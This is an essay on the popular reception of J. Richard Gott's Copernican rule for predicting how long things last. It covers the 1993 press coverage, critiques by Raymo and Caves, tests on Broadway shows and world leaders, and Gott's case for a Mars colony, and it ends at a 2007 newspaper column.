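# The popular reception of J. Richard Gott's method for predicting how long things last

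## Gott's rule and the first press coverage in 1993

Gott's rule is a formula for predicting how long something will last when all you know about it is its present age. J. Richard Gott III, a Princeton astrophysicist, published it in *Nature* on 27 May 1993, in a paper titled "Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects". The paper made the news for its prediction of how long humans will survive. Using little more than the age of *Homo sapiens*, about 200,000 years, Gott calculated with 95% confidence that humans will last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million.

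The paper belongs to a family of doomsday arguments, which infer limits on humanity's future from our position in human history. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie had worked out a version that counts births. They argued that if humans go on to fill the galaxy, anyone alive today is among the very first people to live, which would be a strange coincidence. Gott's best-known version counts years instead. This makes the argument simpler and lets anyone apply it to anything with an age, such as a government or a Broadway musical, which probably explains much of the attention it got outside academic journals.

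### From a random moment to a factor of 39

Gott took his starting assumption from astronomy. Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe, and later astronomers found that the Sun is an ordinary star in an ordinary galaxy. Edwin Hubble saw galaxies receding in equal numbers in every direction, which made ours look like the centre of an explosion, but cosmologists concluded that observers in every galaxy see the same thing. The Copernican principle generalises this reasoning and holds that your location is unlikely to be special. In *A grim reckoning*, a feature for the magazine *New Scientist*, Gott (1997) explains that the principle works because there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is more likely to be in an ordinary one. He applied the principle to time by assuming that the moment at which you observe something is not a special moment in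 its existence.

From there to a prediction is a short walk, which Gott calls the delta-t argument. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, sets it out most clearly. Suppose you come upon something at a moment that has nothing to do with its beginning or its end. You are then equally likely to be at any point in its total duration, so there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of it, outside the first 2.5% and the last 2.5%. Now, 2.5% is one fortieth. If you are at the early edge of that middle stretch, one fortieth of the thing's history has passed and thirty-nine fortieths remain, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the late edge the proportions flip, and the future is only 1/39 as long as the past. For a thing of age t, then:

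t/39 < future duration < 39t, with 95% probability.

The same reasoning works at any level of confidence. Let f be the fraction of the total duration that has already passed. The future is longer than Y times the past exactly when f is smaller than 1/(1 + Y). Since f is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is also 1/(1 + Y). This probability is 2.5% for Y = 39 and 97.5% for Y = 1/39, so there is a 95% chance that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For Y = 1, the probability is 50%, which means even odds that the thing will last at least as long again as it already has.

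Strictly, the formula bounds how long a thing will remain observable, which is until the thing ends or nobody is left to observe it. The 95% is a success rate. If you use the method many times at ordinary moments, about 95% of the ranges should contain the right answer. Bayesian critics later objected to keeping f evenly spread even after you learn the thing's actual age, which in their view relies on an unstated assumption about how long such things usually last.

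### The Berlin Wall and the human species

Gott had the idea in the summer of 1969, between Harvard and graduate study at Princeton, when he visited the Berlin Wall on holiday. The wall was eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, and he hadn't timed his visit to see the wall go up or come down, so he reckoned there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. Its remaining life would be three times its current age at the start of that period and a third of its current age at the end. He therefore told a friend there was a 50% chance that the wall would stand for between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

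Gott's Berlin Wall prediction makes a good story but is weak evidence for his method, since a prediction at 50% confidence comes true half the time even if the method works as intended. Gott also writes that he published the logic in *Nature* because he was intrigued that the approach had seemed to work, so if the wall had fallen in 1970, we might never have heard of it. In the paper he used the 95% confidence level, which is more common in science. At that level, he would have predicted that the wall would last between two and a half months and 312 years more, a range so wide that the prediction would have been unlikely to fail.

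| Confidence | Future as a multiple of the past | Berlin Wall in 1969, aged 8 years | *Homo sapiens*, aged 200,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 2.67 to 24 years | 67,000 to 600,000 years |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 2.5 months to 312 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| 99% | 1/199 to 199 | 15 days to 1,592 years | 1,005 to 39.8 million years |

The human species has existed for 200,000 years. Dividing that by 39 gives a lower limit of about 5,100 more years, and multiplying it by 39 gives an upper limit of 7.8 million. Adding the 200,000 years already past gives a total duration of 205,000 to 8 million years. The two ranges have almost the same upper limit, but their lower limits differ by a factor of 40. The paper's abstract gives only the total, as 0.2 million to 8 million years, so readers could easily mistake it for the time remaining.

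### The headlines

The Associated Press headline was "Repent, The End of the World May be Nearer Than You Think, Astrophysicist Calculates." The *New York Times* chose "Limits Seen on Human Existence." The science writer Chet Raymo opened his 7 June column, Science Musings' *Astrophysicist’s apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless* (1993), with both headlines. He supposed that the hype came from the standing of *Nature*, the convincing precision of the limits and the dense equations in the article, and he thought the Associated Press had summed it up by pairing "repent" with "astrophysicist". He also found it ironic that the readers most drawn to an apocalypse are probably those who most firmly believe that humans are special, and so reject the premise of the calculation.

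The *Times* headline is the more accurate of the two. It closely follows the wording of Gott's abstract, though it omits the 95% confidence level. The Associated Press headline reverses the result. On Gott's figures, there is a 97.5% chance that humans will still exist in 5,100 years and an even chance that they will exist in 200,000 years. At most, readers who had assumed humanity would last for billions of years learned from the headline that there was an argument against that assumption.

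*What's New*, a newsletter of the American Physical Society, covered the argument on 4 June in an item now online as *The Copernican Principle* (1993). Its writer joked that one can ignore an article in *Nature* but has to take it seriously once it reaches the science pages of the *New York Times*, then reduced the argument to the observation that things have a 95% likelihood of being in the middle 95% of their lifetime. The item reported, without naming Gott, that he was 95% sure our species has 0.2 to 8 million years left.

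The newsletter reported humanity's total duration as its future duration. This error hardly affects the upper limit, but it raises the minimum from 5,100 more years to 200,000. In the same week that the Associated Press was telling people to repent, the newsletter thus gave its readers a far more comfortable forecast than the one Gott had made.

The item ends by applying the rule to itself. Gott's theory was then eight days old, so the writer predicted, at the 95% level, that it would die between 8pm that evening and 20 April 1994. The writer seems to have repeated the earlier mistake of multiplying by 40 instead of 39, since 39 times eight days from 4 June ends on 12 April.

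The theory lasted past both dates, so the joke, taken literally, was a failed prediction. It is weak evidence against the rule, because the newsletter covered the theory for being new. Gott later ruled out cases of this kind. He wrote that you cannot use the formula at a friend's wedding to forecast how long the marriage will last, since you are there to witness its beginning. Raymo made a gentler version of the same joke, asking what will have replaced the Copernican principle 7.8 million years from now.

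William Corliss, who compiled the newsletter *Science Frontiers*, was ruder. Corliss (1993), in *Already, Now, We Are Forgotten on Those Stellar Shores*, listed the Copernican principle alongside animal entrails and Tarot cards as a way of telling the future. But he got the numbers right, because he quoted the abstract word for word. He also included a part of the paper that was easy to overlook next to the extinction dates. Gott had concluded that humans are unlikely to colonize the galaxy, and that we should not expect to find a civilization there advanced enough to build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures all the energy a star gives off. Corliss's only criticism was that one of Gott's assumptions might be wrong, but he didn't say which one.

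### Raymo's objections

Raymo's column is the most useful of these early reactions because he explained the argument before he attacked it. In his analogy, your local phone book has 100 pages and there is nothing special about your name, so there is a 95% chance that it appears between pages 2.5 and 97.5. The phone book represents the lifetime of the human species, of which 200,000 years have passed. If we are at page 2.5, each page is worth 80,000 years, and the remaining pages come to 7.8 million years. If we are at page 97.5, each page is worth about 2,050 years, and only 5,100 years remain. This is exactly Gott's derivation, and Raymo distinguished the species' future from its total lifetime, which *What's New* had not done.

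He called the result simple and "essentially meaningless", partly because figures like 5,100 and 7.8 million seem more precise than they are. He wrote that he could say with 99% confidence that our future will last between 1,005 years and 39.8 million years, or with 100% confidence that the end will come sometime between today and the infinite future. The age of the species was also uncertain, with estimates at the time ranging from 100,000 to 250,000 years.

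These complaints are about the headlines. Any statistical range gets wider as you ask for more confidence, and people don't consider opinion polls meaningless for that reason. Uncertainty about our species' age does shift the limits. Starting from 100,000 years, the range is about 2,600 to 3.9 million years, and from 250,000 it is about 6,400 to 9.75 million. But that shift is small compared with the range itself, whose top is some 1,500 times its bottom. Reporters could have addressed the complaints by rounding the numbers and printing the even-odds figure of 200,000 years.

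The rule is also not as empty as Raymo made out. It gives humans about a one in 5,000 chance of lasting another billion years. That is a very strong conclusion to draw from one number and an assumption, and a sceptic might have done better to object that the rule's conclusions are too strong.

Raymo's argument from fossils was stronger. He pointed out that a typical species survives for between 1 million and 10 million years, and a typical mammal species for between half a million and 5 million. Biologists had long known this, so he asked what the Copernican principle added. Gott saw the agreement between the fossil record and his own estimate as support for his method. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals 300,000, and mammal species 2 million on average. He found it sobering that his estimate was in the same range, even though it didn't assume that humans are a typical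 mammal species.

But the two ranges agree well only at their upper limits. When Gott worked out a 95% range from the mammal data, he got a future of 50,000 to 7.4 million years, with a lower limit ten times higher than his rule gives. The fossil evidence therefore most weakens the prediction of a possible early end, which had made the story frightening. Gott accepted that records of similar things may give a narrower range where they exist, but he argued that none exist for intelligent species because we know of only one. The disagreement is therefore about whether to group humans with other mammals for this purpose or treat them as a class of their own.

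Raymo also objected to the principle itself. He accepted it as a guide for research but denied that it is science in the way the law of gravity is, because no experiment can verify or falsify it and nobody can derive it from other principles. Gott disagreed, citing the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific hypothesis be falsifiable, and pointed to tests he had run on things like Broadway plays. Both are partly right. You can count how often the rule succeeds across a few dozen plays, but you can't test it that way on the human species, where there is one case and the earliest limit is 5,100 years off.

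Raymo's most fundamental objection takes up only a few lines of the column. He wrote that neither the Copernican principle nor the fossil record is likely to be an adequate guide to our future, because technology is a new factor that might wipe us out early or reset the Copernican clock. He guessed that we would create artificial intelligence more advanced than our own in far less than 5,100 years, and maybe less than 100, and he thought it unclear what this would mean for the species. If he was right, 1993 was close to a turning point in a 200,000-year history, and the delta-t argument does not apply, because it assumes that we are observing at an ordinary moment.

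Gott took up this line of thought in his 1997 article, though he did not mention Raymo. He argued that if a twentieth-century discovery did guarantee our lineage a billion-year future, nearly all the intelligent observers in that lineage would live after the discovery, and you would most likely be one of them. He therefore told readers to ask themselves why they were not already intelligent machines. This is a real answer, but it relies on the Carter-Leslie form of the argument because it counts observers, whereas the headline calculation counted years. It also assumes that future intelligent machines would count as the same kind of observer as us.

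It also deals only with the hopeful half of what Raymo said. As for the other half, under the rule the chance that humans die out within the next hundred years is about one in 2,000, whatever people are inventing. Someone who thinks the danger is greater because of what they know about weapons or machines is using the kind of information that the rule leaves out.

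## Timothy Ferris's New Yorker article and the dispute it started

On 12 July 1999, six years after the *Nature* paper, *The New Yorker* published *How to Predict Everything*, a five-page article on Gott's rule by the science writer Timothy Ferris, who had interviewed Gott. Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, read the article and was astonished enough to write a rebuttal, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), and to offer Gott a bet.

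### Ferris's article

Ferris let Gott do much of the explaining. In the long extracts reprinted by the blog Farnam Street, Gott tells the Berlin Wall story and derives his limits from it. The article also gave the right figures for the human species, which the American Physical Society's newsletter had failed to do in 1993. In the Berlin Wall story, however, the lower limit mistakenly appears as two-thirds of a year instead of two and two-thirds years. Gott also explained that shoppers often find themselves in the longest supermarket queue because long queues hold more people, so a randomly chosen shopper is probably in one.

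Ferris was only mildly sceptical. He asks in his subtitle whether Gott has "really found a way", and he admits that the predictions are "well, broad". He had asked his friends how long humans would last, and most of them guessed either less than 200 years or more than ten million. Gott's rule gives those two answers a combined probability of about 2%, nearly all of it for the longer one.

Gott told Ferris that people like to think they live in special times, near the beginning or end of things, because it is more dramatic. But some would say that ours really is a special time, with its moon landings, genetic engineering and nuclear energy. Gott replied that most people live in high-population centuries, just as most people come from larger-than-average cities. Since people make discoveries, a typical person should expect to live when others are making a lot of them.

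This argument explains why an ordinary person might be surrounded by new inventions, but it doesn't show whether those inventions are dangerous. It is also hard to reconcile with the calculation it is meant to defend. Gott's range for humanity assumes that you are equally likely to live at any point in the history of the species, which can't be true if you are more likely to live in a crowded century.

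### Forty-four shows

The article's best evidence for the rule was a test on theatre shows. On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his paper, Gott looked up all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker* and phoned the theatres to ask when each had opened. By the time Ferris wrote, 36 had closed, all within Gott's 95% limits, and Gott said he was "batting a thousand". Gott reported that by 2007, 40 had closed, all within the limits, and the four still running had passed their lower limits.

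*Marisol* had been open for seven days, so the rule gave it between four hours and 39 weeks more. It lasted another ten days. *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days, which gave it between 100 days and 414 years, and it ran for another 2,663 days.

The top of each range is 39 × 39 = 1,521 times the bottom, so a show is unlikely to fall outside it. *Cats* could only have missed by closing within 100 days or by running into the twenty-fifth century, and nobody could have observed the second outcome yet. As Caves put it, anyone could have written down a very wide range and had the same success. The rule predicts that about two of the 44 shows should have fallen outside their limits, rather than none. If the shows are independent, the chance of no misses in 40 is about 13%. The result is compatible with the rule, but also with many other rules that give ranges this wide.

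Caves thought it better to test the rule on the high probability it gives to very long futures. He checked on *Cats* on 30 November 1999, when it had run for 6,263 days. The rule gave the show an even chance of lasting another 17 years and a one in five chance of lasting another 68.6. It closed 285 days later by Gott's own day count, which was still inside the 95% range that began at 161 days.

### What changes when you learn the age

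Caves's rebuttal distinguishes between knowing and not knowing how long something has already lasted, which Gott's argument doesn't do. If you walk past a theatre where a show is running, but don't know when it opened, tonight is equally likely to be any night of its run. The chance that its future is at least Y times as long as its past is therefore 1/(1 + Y). This is true whether the show runs for a week or for twenty years, so you don't need to know how long shows usually last. Caves accepts Gott's rule in this form, but you can't forecast anything with it because you don't know how long the show has already run.

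Now you ask at the box office and learn that the show opened t days ago. The shows that matter are the ones that reach age t, and you want to know how many of them go on to reach (1 + Y)t. Write Π(T) for the probability that a show lasts at least T days. Then:

P(future ≥ Yt, given age t) = Π((1 + Y)t) / Π(t)

Π comes from the prior, the probabilities you give to the possible total durations before you take the present age into account. Learning the age rules out every duration shorter than t and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, and the Copernican principle has no further effect.

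For this expression to equal 1/(1 + Y) at every age, Π(T) must fall as 1/T. The prior density w(T) is the rate at which Π(T) falls, so Gott's predictions require

w(T) ∝ 1/T².

With this prior, the risk that a thing is about to end is inversely proportional to its age. A show that has run for ten years would be a tenth as likely to close tomorrow as one that has run for a year. Some things may behave like that, but the delta-t argument gives no reason to think so, because it contains no information about how long anything lasts.

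Caves tried two alternatives to show how much the prediction depends on the choice of prior, though he wasn't committed to either. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gave it an even chance of publishing for at least another 123. Caves calculated that if an established journal faces a constant risk of closure, with an average remaining life of 60 years, the chance is only 13%. If the risk falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's rule requires, the chance is about 30% in the version he tried.

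His most vivid example is a hostage who knows that poison gas will fill the room when a timer has run for 30 minutes. The hostage wakes and sees that it has run for 20. Gott's rule gives a two-in-three chance that at least ten minutes remain, and a 95% range that extends to 13 hours, but the hostage has exactly ten minutes left. If someone had covered the dial, the hostage could reasonably have treated every split of the 30 minutes into past and future as equally likely.

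The same distinction further weakens the Broadway test. Gott chose his 44 shows by date, without regard to their ages. The rule should work for such a sample whatever the prior, so he confirmed roughly that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day on Broadway.

Caves also accused Gott of offering a universal rule that ignores everything else you might know. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland call this reading uncharitable. Gott had written in *Nature* that his estimate for humans was arguably the best available "short of having actual data" on other intelligent species, and in 1994 he agreed that the rule doesn't apply to a radioactive particle whose decay rate you know.

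Caves returned to the subject in a second paper with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), which listed the things to which Gott had applied the rule. They include Christianity, Microsoft and Gott himself, who at age 46.3 predicted that he would live at most 1,806 more years. Caves concluded that Gott's cautions "don't cramp his style much". I think Monton and Kierland are right about what Gott published and Caves is right about what the public heard, since Caves found no sign of any restriction in what Gott told Ferris.

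At least one reader saw a problem with Gott's method from Ferris's article alone. ChemEd X's *How to Predict Everything*, a short notice for chemistry teachers, recommended the article but pointed out that the method would make a 100-year-old likely to live to 110 or 120.

### Jeffreys's trams

Gott already had an explanation of where his prior came from. In 1994 a critic named P. Buch had set out a Bayesian version of the argument in a letter to *Nature*, and Gott adopted it as a second justification. He explains this version with a problem from a 1939 book by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town that numbers its trams from 1 upwards, and the first thing he sees is tram number 100. The problem is to estimate how many trams the town has.

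Jeffreys began with a vague prior proportional to 1/n, which gives the range from 100 to 1,000 trams the same weight as the range from 1,000 to 10,000. If the town has n trams, the chance of meeting number 100 is 1/n, or zero if n is below 100. Multiplying the two gives 1/n², and from this it follows that

P(at least N trams) = 100/N.

So there is a 50% chance of 200 trams or more, and a 10% chance of 1,000 or more. Gott's rule is the same calculation with a thing's age in place of the tram number and its total duration in place of the number of trams.

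Caves replied that this calculation leaves out a factor. Something that lasts ten years is ten times as likely to be in progress on a random day as something that lasts one year. Finding the thing in progress should therefore multiply the prior by its total duration, T. This cancels the factor of 1/T that comes from learning its age, so Gott's rule requires a prior of 1/T² instead of Jeffreys's 1/T.

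Gott answered with a version of the tram example set in your home town. People are more likely to come from big towns, which brings in the same extra factor. He agreed that if you had data on the sizes of towns, the two factors would cancel and you could conclude from the tram number only that there are at least 100 trams. But he argued that if you don't know how big towns tend to be, your prior for your home town is still 1/n after you allow for the extra factor, so the answer doesn't change.

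The two men disagree less about the mathematics than this exchange suggests. Caves noted in 2008 that a 1/T² prior for all things of a kind amounts to a 1/T prior for the ones you find in progress. He also called Gott's rule "your best bet" when you can't identify any time scale, but he thought you usually can. For example, a play depends on changing tastes and on its cast, and a government depends on the length of a generation. Gott held that he used the vague prior because he didn't know the scale, and that he didn't need to believe there was none.

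Monton and Kierland found Gott's case for the vague prior circular, since he recommended it partly because it agrees with the Copernican principle, which won't persuade anyone who doubts the delta-t argument. They preferred a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that it is the only prior whose predictions don't depend on when you start the clock or what units you use. They also defended the more modest claim that a thing's age can be evidence of how long it will last. In their example, a visitor to another planet who knows nothing about geysers finds one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another that has been erupting for ten years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to last longer. The example supports their claim well, but it doesn't justify a factor of exactly 39. Monton had been much harsher in Monton and Roush (2001), *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, which called Gott's argument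 self-refuting.

### Six old dogs

Caves wanted a bet on the rule's even-odds predictions that would be settled while both men were alive, so he chose dogs as the subject. In late 1999 he emailed his department for details of people's pets, received 24 replies, and put a notarized list of the dogs in his personnel file. Six of the dogs were more than ten years old. For each, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age on 3 December 1999.

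Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of doubling its age. Gott would win $2,000 if it did and lose $1,000 if it didn't, so a believer in the rule should expect to gain

½ × $2,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $500 per dog,

or $3,000 on all six. He would lose money overall only if fewer than two dogs made it, and the chance of that is 7/64, or about 11%. Caves's first paper put the expected gain at $6,000, and the figure survived into the version that *Contemporary Physics* printed. You get that number if you forget to subtract the losses. The 2008 paper has the correct $3,000.

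Gott turned the bet down. "I don't do bets," he told a reporter for Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), adding that this one was biased. He said his formula would work for a dog picked at random from the 24, and he expected the 95% limits to hold for about 95% of them. By Gott's later count, all 24 dogs were alive and past their lower limits in April 2000. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, could outlive their upper limits without breaking the longevity record of 29.4 years. But he would not apply the formula to the oldest dogs alone, because they were "special by definition".

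Caves answered that Gott makes predictions about individual things whose ages he knows, but will bet only on a whole sample chosen without regard to age. In 2008 Caves contacted the dogs' owners and found that all six dogs had died. None could have doubled its age before December 2009, so Caves would have won all $6,000.

Gott was right that choosing the oldest dogs makes the rule invalid. But he also wrote that the rule should work for your own dog, because your dog is not likely to be special. If your dog is twelve, the rule gives it an even chance of reaching 24, and its prospects are the same whether Caves picked it from a list or you already owned it. The 95% is a success rate across dogs of all ages, and it can be badly wrong for a dog of any particular age. Gott had similarly found that, for people, the rule works best with the middle-aged and worse with the very young and very old.

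Caves had the stronger argument, but his example was dogs, whose lifespan is well known. His bet is a good reason not to use Gott's rule on dogs, but it doesn't settle whether to use the rule on the human species.

### Glanz and the White Sox

James Glanz, a science writer at *The New York Times*, heard about the rule from Gott at a late-night lecture in Princeton in the summer of 1996. He worried that something was wrong with the reasoning and did not write about it at the time. Ferris's article and Caves's rebuttal changed his mind, and his essay, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000), appeared on 8 February.

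Glanz, a fan of the Chicago White Sox, had asked Gott at the end of the lecture how much longer he would have to wait for the team to win baseball's World Series. It had last won in 1917, 79 years earlier. Gott gave a 95% chance that the team would not win in the next two years but would win before 5077, if it still existed. The White Sox won in 2005, and Gott counted this as a success.

Caves compared the prediction with a simple alternative. In 1996 Gott's rule gave the White Sox a probability of 9/88, or 0.10, of winning by 2005. If you assume instead that each of 30 teams has an equal chance every year, the probability is 1 − (29/30)⁹, or 0.26. This cruder model did better, although a single title is weak evidence. The two differ more over long droughts. Gott's rule gave a 50% chance that the White Sox would wait at least another 79 years, while the equal-chance model gave about 7%.

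Glanz explained the central objection well, reporting that on Caves's analysis, Gott's forecast for the Soviet Union was a lucky guess unless you knew nothing about the politics, history or industry of any country. He also included Gott's reply that the formula is most useful where prior information is weak, as it is for intelligent species.

Ferris was less careful with the mathematics. He wrote that the number 39 is based on the area under a "bell curve", but the rule assumes a flat distribution, in which an observer is equally likely to see a thing at any point in its duration. He also reported that humanity is likely to last another 200,000 to 8 million years, but those are Gott's limits for the total lifespan of the species. The physicists' newsletter had made the same mistake.

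In April 2000 Caves submitted a paper to *Nature*, which had published Gott's original article. The journal rejected the paper on the grounds that it had already published enough technical comment on Gott's article. Caves counted one such comment, Buch's letter of 1994.

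## Gott's own popular accounts and the case for colonizing space

Gott had begun explaining his rule to the public before Ferris wrote about it, and he wanted people to act on it by settling Mars soon. His popular accounts mix amusing predictions about plays and politicians with a serious argument about human survival, and he used the success of the predictions to support that argument.

### Magazine, television and newspaper

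In his 1997 article for *New Scientist*, Gott invited readers to try the formula that same day on their relationship, their employer or their country. He treated the magazine's arrival as a random moment because it comes at no particular point in the history of any of these. He ruled out weddings, and he also ruled out the universe because intelligent observers appeared long after the Big Bang and see only part of its history. He told readers that statistics on people who have died would give a better estimate of their own remaining years than his formula. Caves later found this kind of caution missing from the *New Yorker* article.

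Ferris also put Gott on television in PBS's *Life Beyond Earth*, a two-hour film about the search for life on other worlds that Ferris wrote and narrated. In the accompanying PBS interview, *J. Richard Gott III*, Gott derived the rule and applied it to human spaceflight, which was then 37 years old. That dates the interview to 1998 or early 1999, shortly before the *New Yorker* article. He predicted that human spaceflight would last between 11 months and 1,443 years more. Gott remembered people in the 1960s saying that it would be easier to go to the Moon in the 1990s. He said it had turned out to be harder because governments were willing to spend less.

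On 1 January 2000 *The Wall Street Journal* published Gott's predictions for how long 14 famous things would last, including Stonehenge, Christianity, Microsoft, Oxford University and the newspaper itself. Gott reported in 2007 that all 14 still existed and that seven had passed their lower limits. The predictions were likely to hold up that long. Even Microsoft, one of the youngest, had an upper limit more than nine centuries away, so by 2007 a prediction could have failed only if something had ended before its lower limit. Gott's rule gives each thing a 2.5% chance of ending that early. If the 14 are independent, the chance that none of them does is about 70%.

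The reporter, Rachel Silverman, also asked when the Dow Jones share index would next have a record one-day fall. The existing record, 554 points, was 723 days old. Gott predicted with 95% confidence that it would be broken between 7 November 1999 and 31 December 2076, unless people stopped recording the index first. The index fell by 617 points on 14 April 2000. Gott emailed Silverman the news, and she replied "Cool!" The prediction was safe because the window was 77 years long and a record measured in points gets easier to break as the index rises.

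### The last chapter of a book on time travel

Gott returned to the rule in the last chapter of *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* (2001), a popular book mostly about whether physics permits travel into the past. In that chapter he forecast that *The New York Times* would last another 3.8 to 5,811 years, according to SpaceWar's promotional summary of the same title (2001).

The chapter also applies the Copernican principle to time travel, the book's main subject. Only an enormously powerful civilization could build a machine for visiting the past. If many civilizations became that powerful, Gott argued, you would probably be living in one. You aren't, so such civilizations must be rare, and so must time travel. He reasoned in the same way about space. If only a tiny fraction of all the humans who will ever live came from Earth, we would be special for being among them, so humans will probably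 not leave in large numbers. He thought we would probably abandon human spaceflight and that this would be a tragic mistake.

The physicist Sean Carroll was lukewarm about the rule when he reviewed Gott's *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe* in *Physics Today* (2002). He used it to predict that the Internet, then 33 years old, would last between another 10 months and another 1,320 years. The upper limit should be 1,287 years, because Carroll multiplied by 40 instead of 39, the same mistake the physicists' newsletter had made in 1993. He wrote that the prediction was of little help to investors and planners but was a useful check on the temptation to extrapolate the present indefinitely, which seems a fair assessment of what the rule can do.

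A reader's review on the website Cloggie, also titled *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe*, contains the same mistake. The reviewer enjoyed everything except the last chapter, which "could've just as well been left out", and objected that humans are special in many ways. Gott's argument assumes only that our moment is ordinary, which is compatible with our species being special.

*Time travel* (2001), Princeton University's news story about the book, left out the rule. But Gott told the university that he would like to travel a couple of hundred thousand years into the future to see what had become of the human race, "if it had survived". His rule gives the human race about an even chance of surviving that long.

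### World leaders

Other people began testing the rule within months of the *Nature* paper. In September 1993 the mathematicians Peter Landsberg, Jeff Dewynne and Colin Please applied it to Britain's Conservative government, which had been in power for 14 years. They predicted with 95% confidence that it would last between 4.3 months and 546 years more. It lost power 3.6 years later, in May 1997. The prediction was correct, but in practice it would have failed only if the government had fallen by early February 1994.

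Gott's largest test is much better because, unlike the Broadway test, it gave the rule plenty of chances to fail. He took all 313 heads of state and heads of government of independent countries on 27 May 1993, and compared how long each had served with how long each went on to serve. By July 2003, the rule was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. That is a success rate of 94.55%, assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100. The 17 failures were close to the 15.6 that the rule predicts for 312 cases.

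But Gott again chose every leader in power on a single date. As Caves had pointed out about the shows, the rule should work for a sample like that no matter how long leaders usually last. Gott also cited the political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who studied 2,256 leaders and found that time already in power was the most reliable predictor of time remaining. This is good evidence that a leader's time in office is informative, but it comes from data about leaders, not from the Copernican principle.

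Gott accepted that such data can give narrower ranges, and demonstrated it with Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days. He compared three 95% predictions of how much longer Clinton would serve:

| Information used | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton's 127 days in office | 3 days | 4,953 days |
| How long earlier presidents served | 72 days | 4,295 days |
| Earlier presidents and the constitutional rules | 226 days | 2,796 days |

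Clinton left office after another 2,795 days, so all three predictions were correct, the last by a single day. Gott compared the predictions to X-ray telescopes. One telescope may locate a source within a box one degree across, and a better one within a box half that width, but this doesn't make the first telescope wrong.

Gott's 95% range for Clinton's time in office was right, but the probabilities within it made for a bad forecast. By Gott's rule, there was an even chance that Clinton would be out of office by 1 October 1993, and only a 127/1,461 chance, or about 9%, that he would complete his first term. Anyone who knew that American presidents serve fixed terms, and usually finish them, would have rejected both figures.

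As with Caves's dogs, a rule can be right for 95% of a group and still give very poor predictions for some of its members. The human species is a single case, but if people applied the rule in every year of its existence, about 95% of their predictions would be right by arithmetic, however long humans last. A commenter called Bloix made the same point about the Berlin Wall in response to Brian Weatherson's *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber. Someone who predicted the wall's future every month would have been right about 95% of the time and always wrong just before it fell.

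You can't use that arithmetic, or any number of correct predictions about presidents, to determine whether your own century is unusually dangerous or safe.

### The argument for a colony on Mars

Gott argued for settling space because humans, while they live only on Earth, are exposed to the kinds of disaster that end other mammal species. In his view, a self-supporting colony would be a form of life insurance, and even one might as much as double our long-term chances of survival.

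Gott used his rule to argue that colonizing space was urgent. Human spaceflight was 45 years old in 2006, so by the rule it had an even chance of ending within another 45 years. The human species is more than 4,000 times older and will probably last far longer. If spaceflight ends before anyone has founded a colony, humans may be stranded on Earth until they go extinct. Gott therefore wanted a colony on Mars within 45 years, and it had to be self-supporting because governments might stop paying for supplies, just as China had given up its great sea voyages in the fifteenth century.

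He then tried to show that this was affordable. His colony would start with eight people willing to stay and have children. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space settlements, had estimated that a closed system for living in space needs 50 tons per person. Gott added transport figures from the engineer Robert Zubrin. He relied on Ares V, a heavy rocket NASA was then planning, which could put 26.6 tons on Mars per launch. He allowed 11 years to develop it and then four launches every two years, for a total of 68 launches.

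| | Tons on the surface of Mars |
|---|---|
| Living system for eight people | 400 |
| Two crew transports and two emergency return vehicles | 101 |
| **Total needed** | **501** |
| **Deliverable by 68 Ares V launches** | **1,808** |
| Deliverable by matching NASA's previous 45 years | 2,146 |

The last figure is too high. Gott counted 77 tons lifted into orbit for each of 115 shuttle flights, but a shuttle could carry less than 30 tons of cargo, so most of that weight must be the shuttle itself. Even at 30 tons per flight, NASA's past effort would be equivalent to about 1,040 tons on Mars, twice what the plan needs.

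Gott calculated that if each couple had four children, eight colonists could become 8,000 in 300 years and 8 million in 600. They would have to live ten metres underground and limit their time on the surface to about 31 hours a week. He estimated that radiation would still cut their average life expectancy from 77.1 years to 70.7, which he called a worthy sacrifice.

The same Copernican reasoning makes large-scale colonization look unlikely. In 1997 Gott put our chance of colonizing the whole galaxy at about one in a billion, because success would place you among the first billionth of all humans. He was more hopeful about a single extra planet. He treated Earth as tram number 1 in Jeffreys's problem, which gives an even chance of at least two trams. His method therefore gave the colony he recommended about an even chance, but the more a colony multiplied the human population, the less likely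 it would be under that method.

Most of this argument doesn't depend on Gott's rule. The case for not keeping everyone on one planet rests on what we know about extinctions, and Gott's fear for the space programme comes partly from its history. In 1969 Wernher von Braun had plans to land people on Mars by 1982, and in 1989 President Bush proposed 2019 as the date. The rule adds a numerical estimate to these worries, and it was the estimate that newspapers reported.

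### Tierney's 46-year deadline

On 17 July 2007 the columnist John Tierney presented Gott's argument in *The New York Times* under the headline "A Survival Imperative for Space Colonization". Tierney wrote that humanity needed a working colony on Mars within 46 years to ensure its long-term survival. Gott's earlier figure was 45 years, and it had risen by one because human spaceflight was now a year older.

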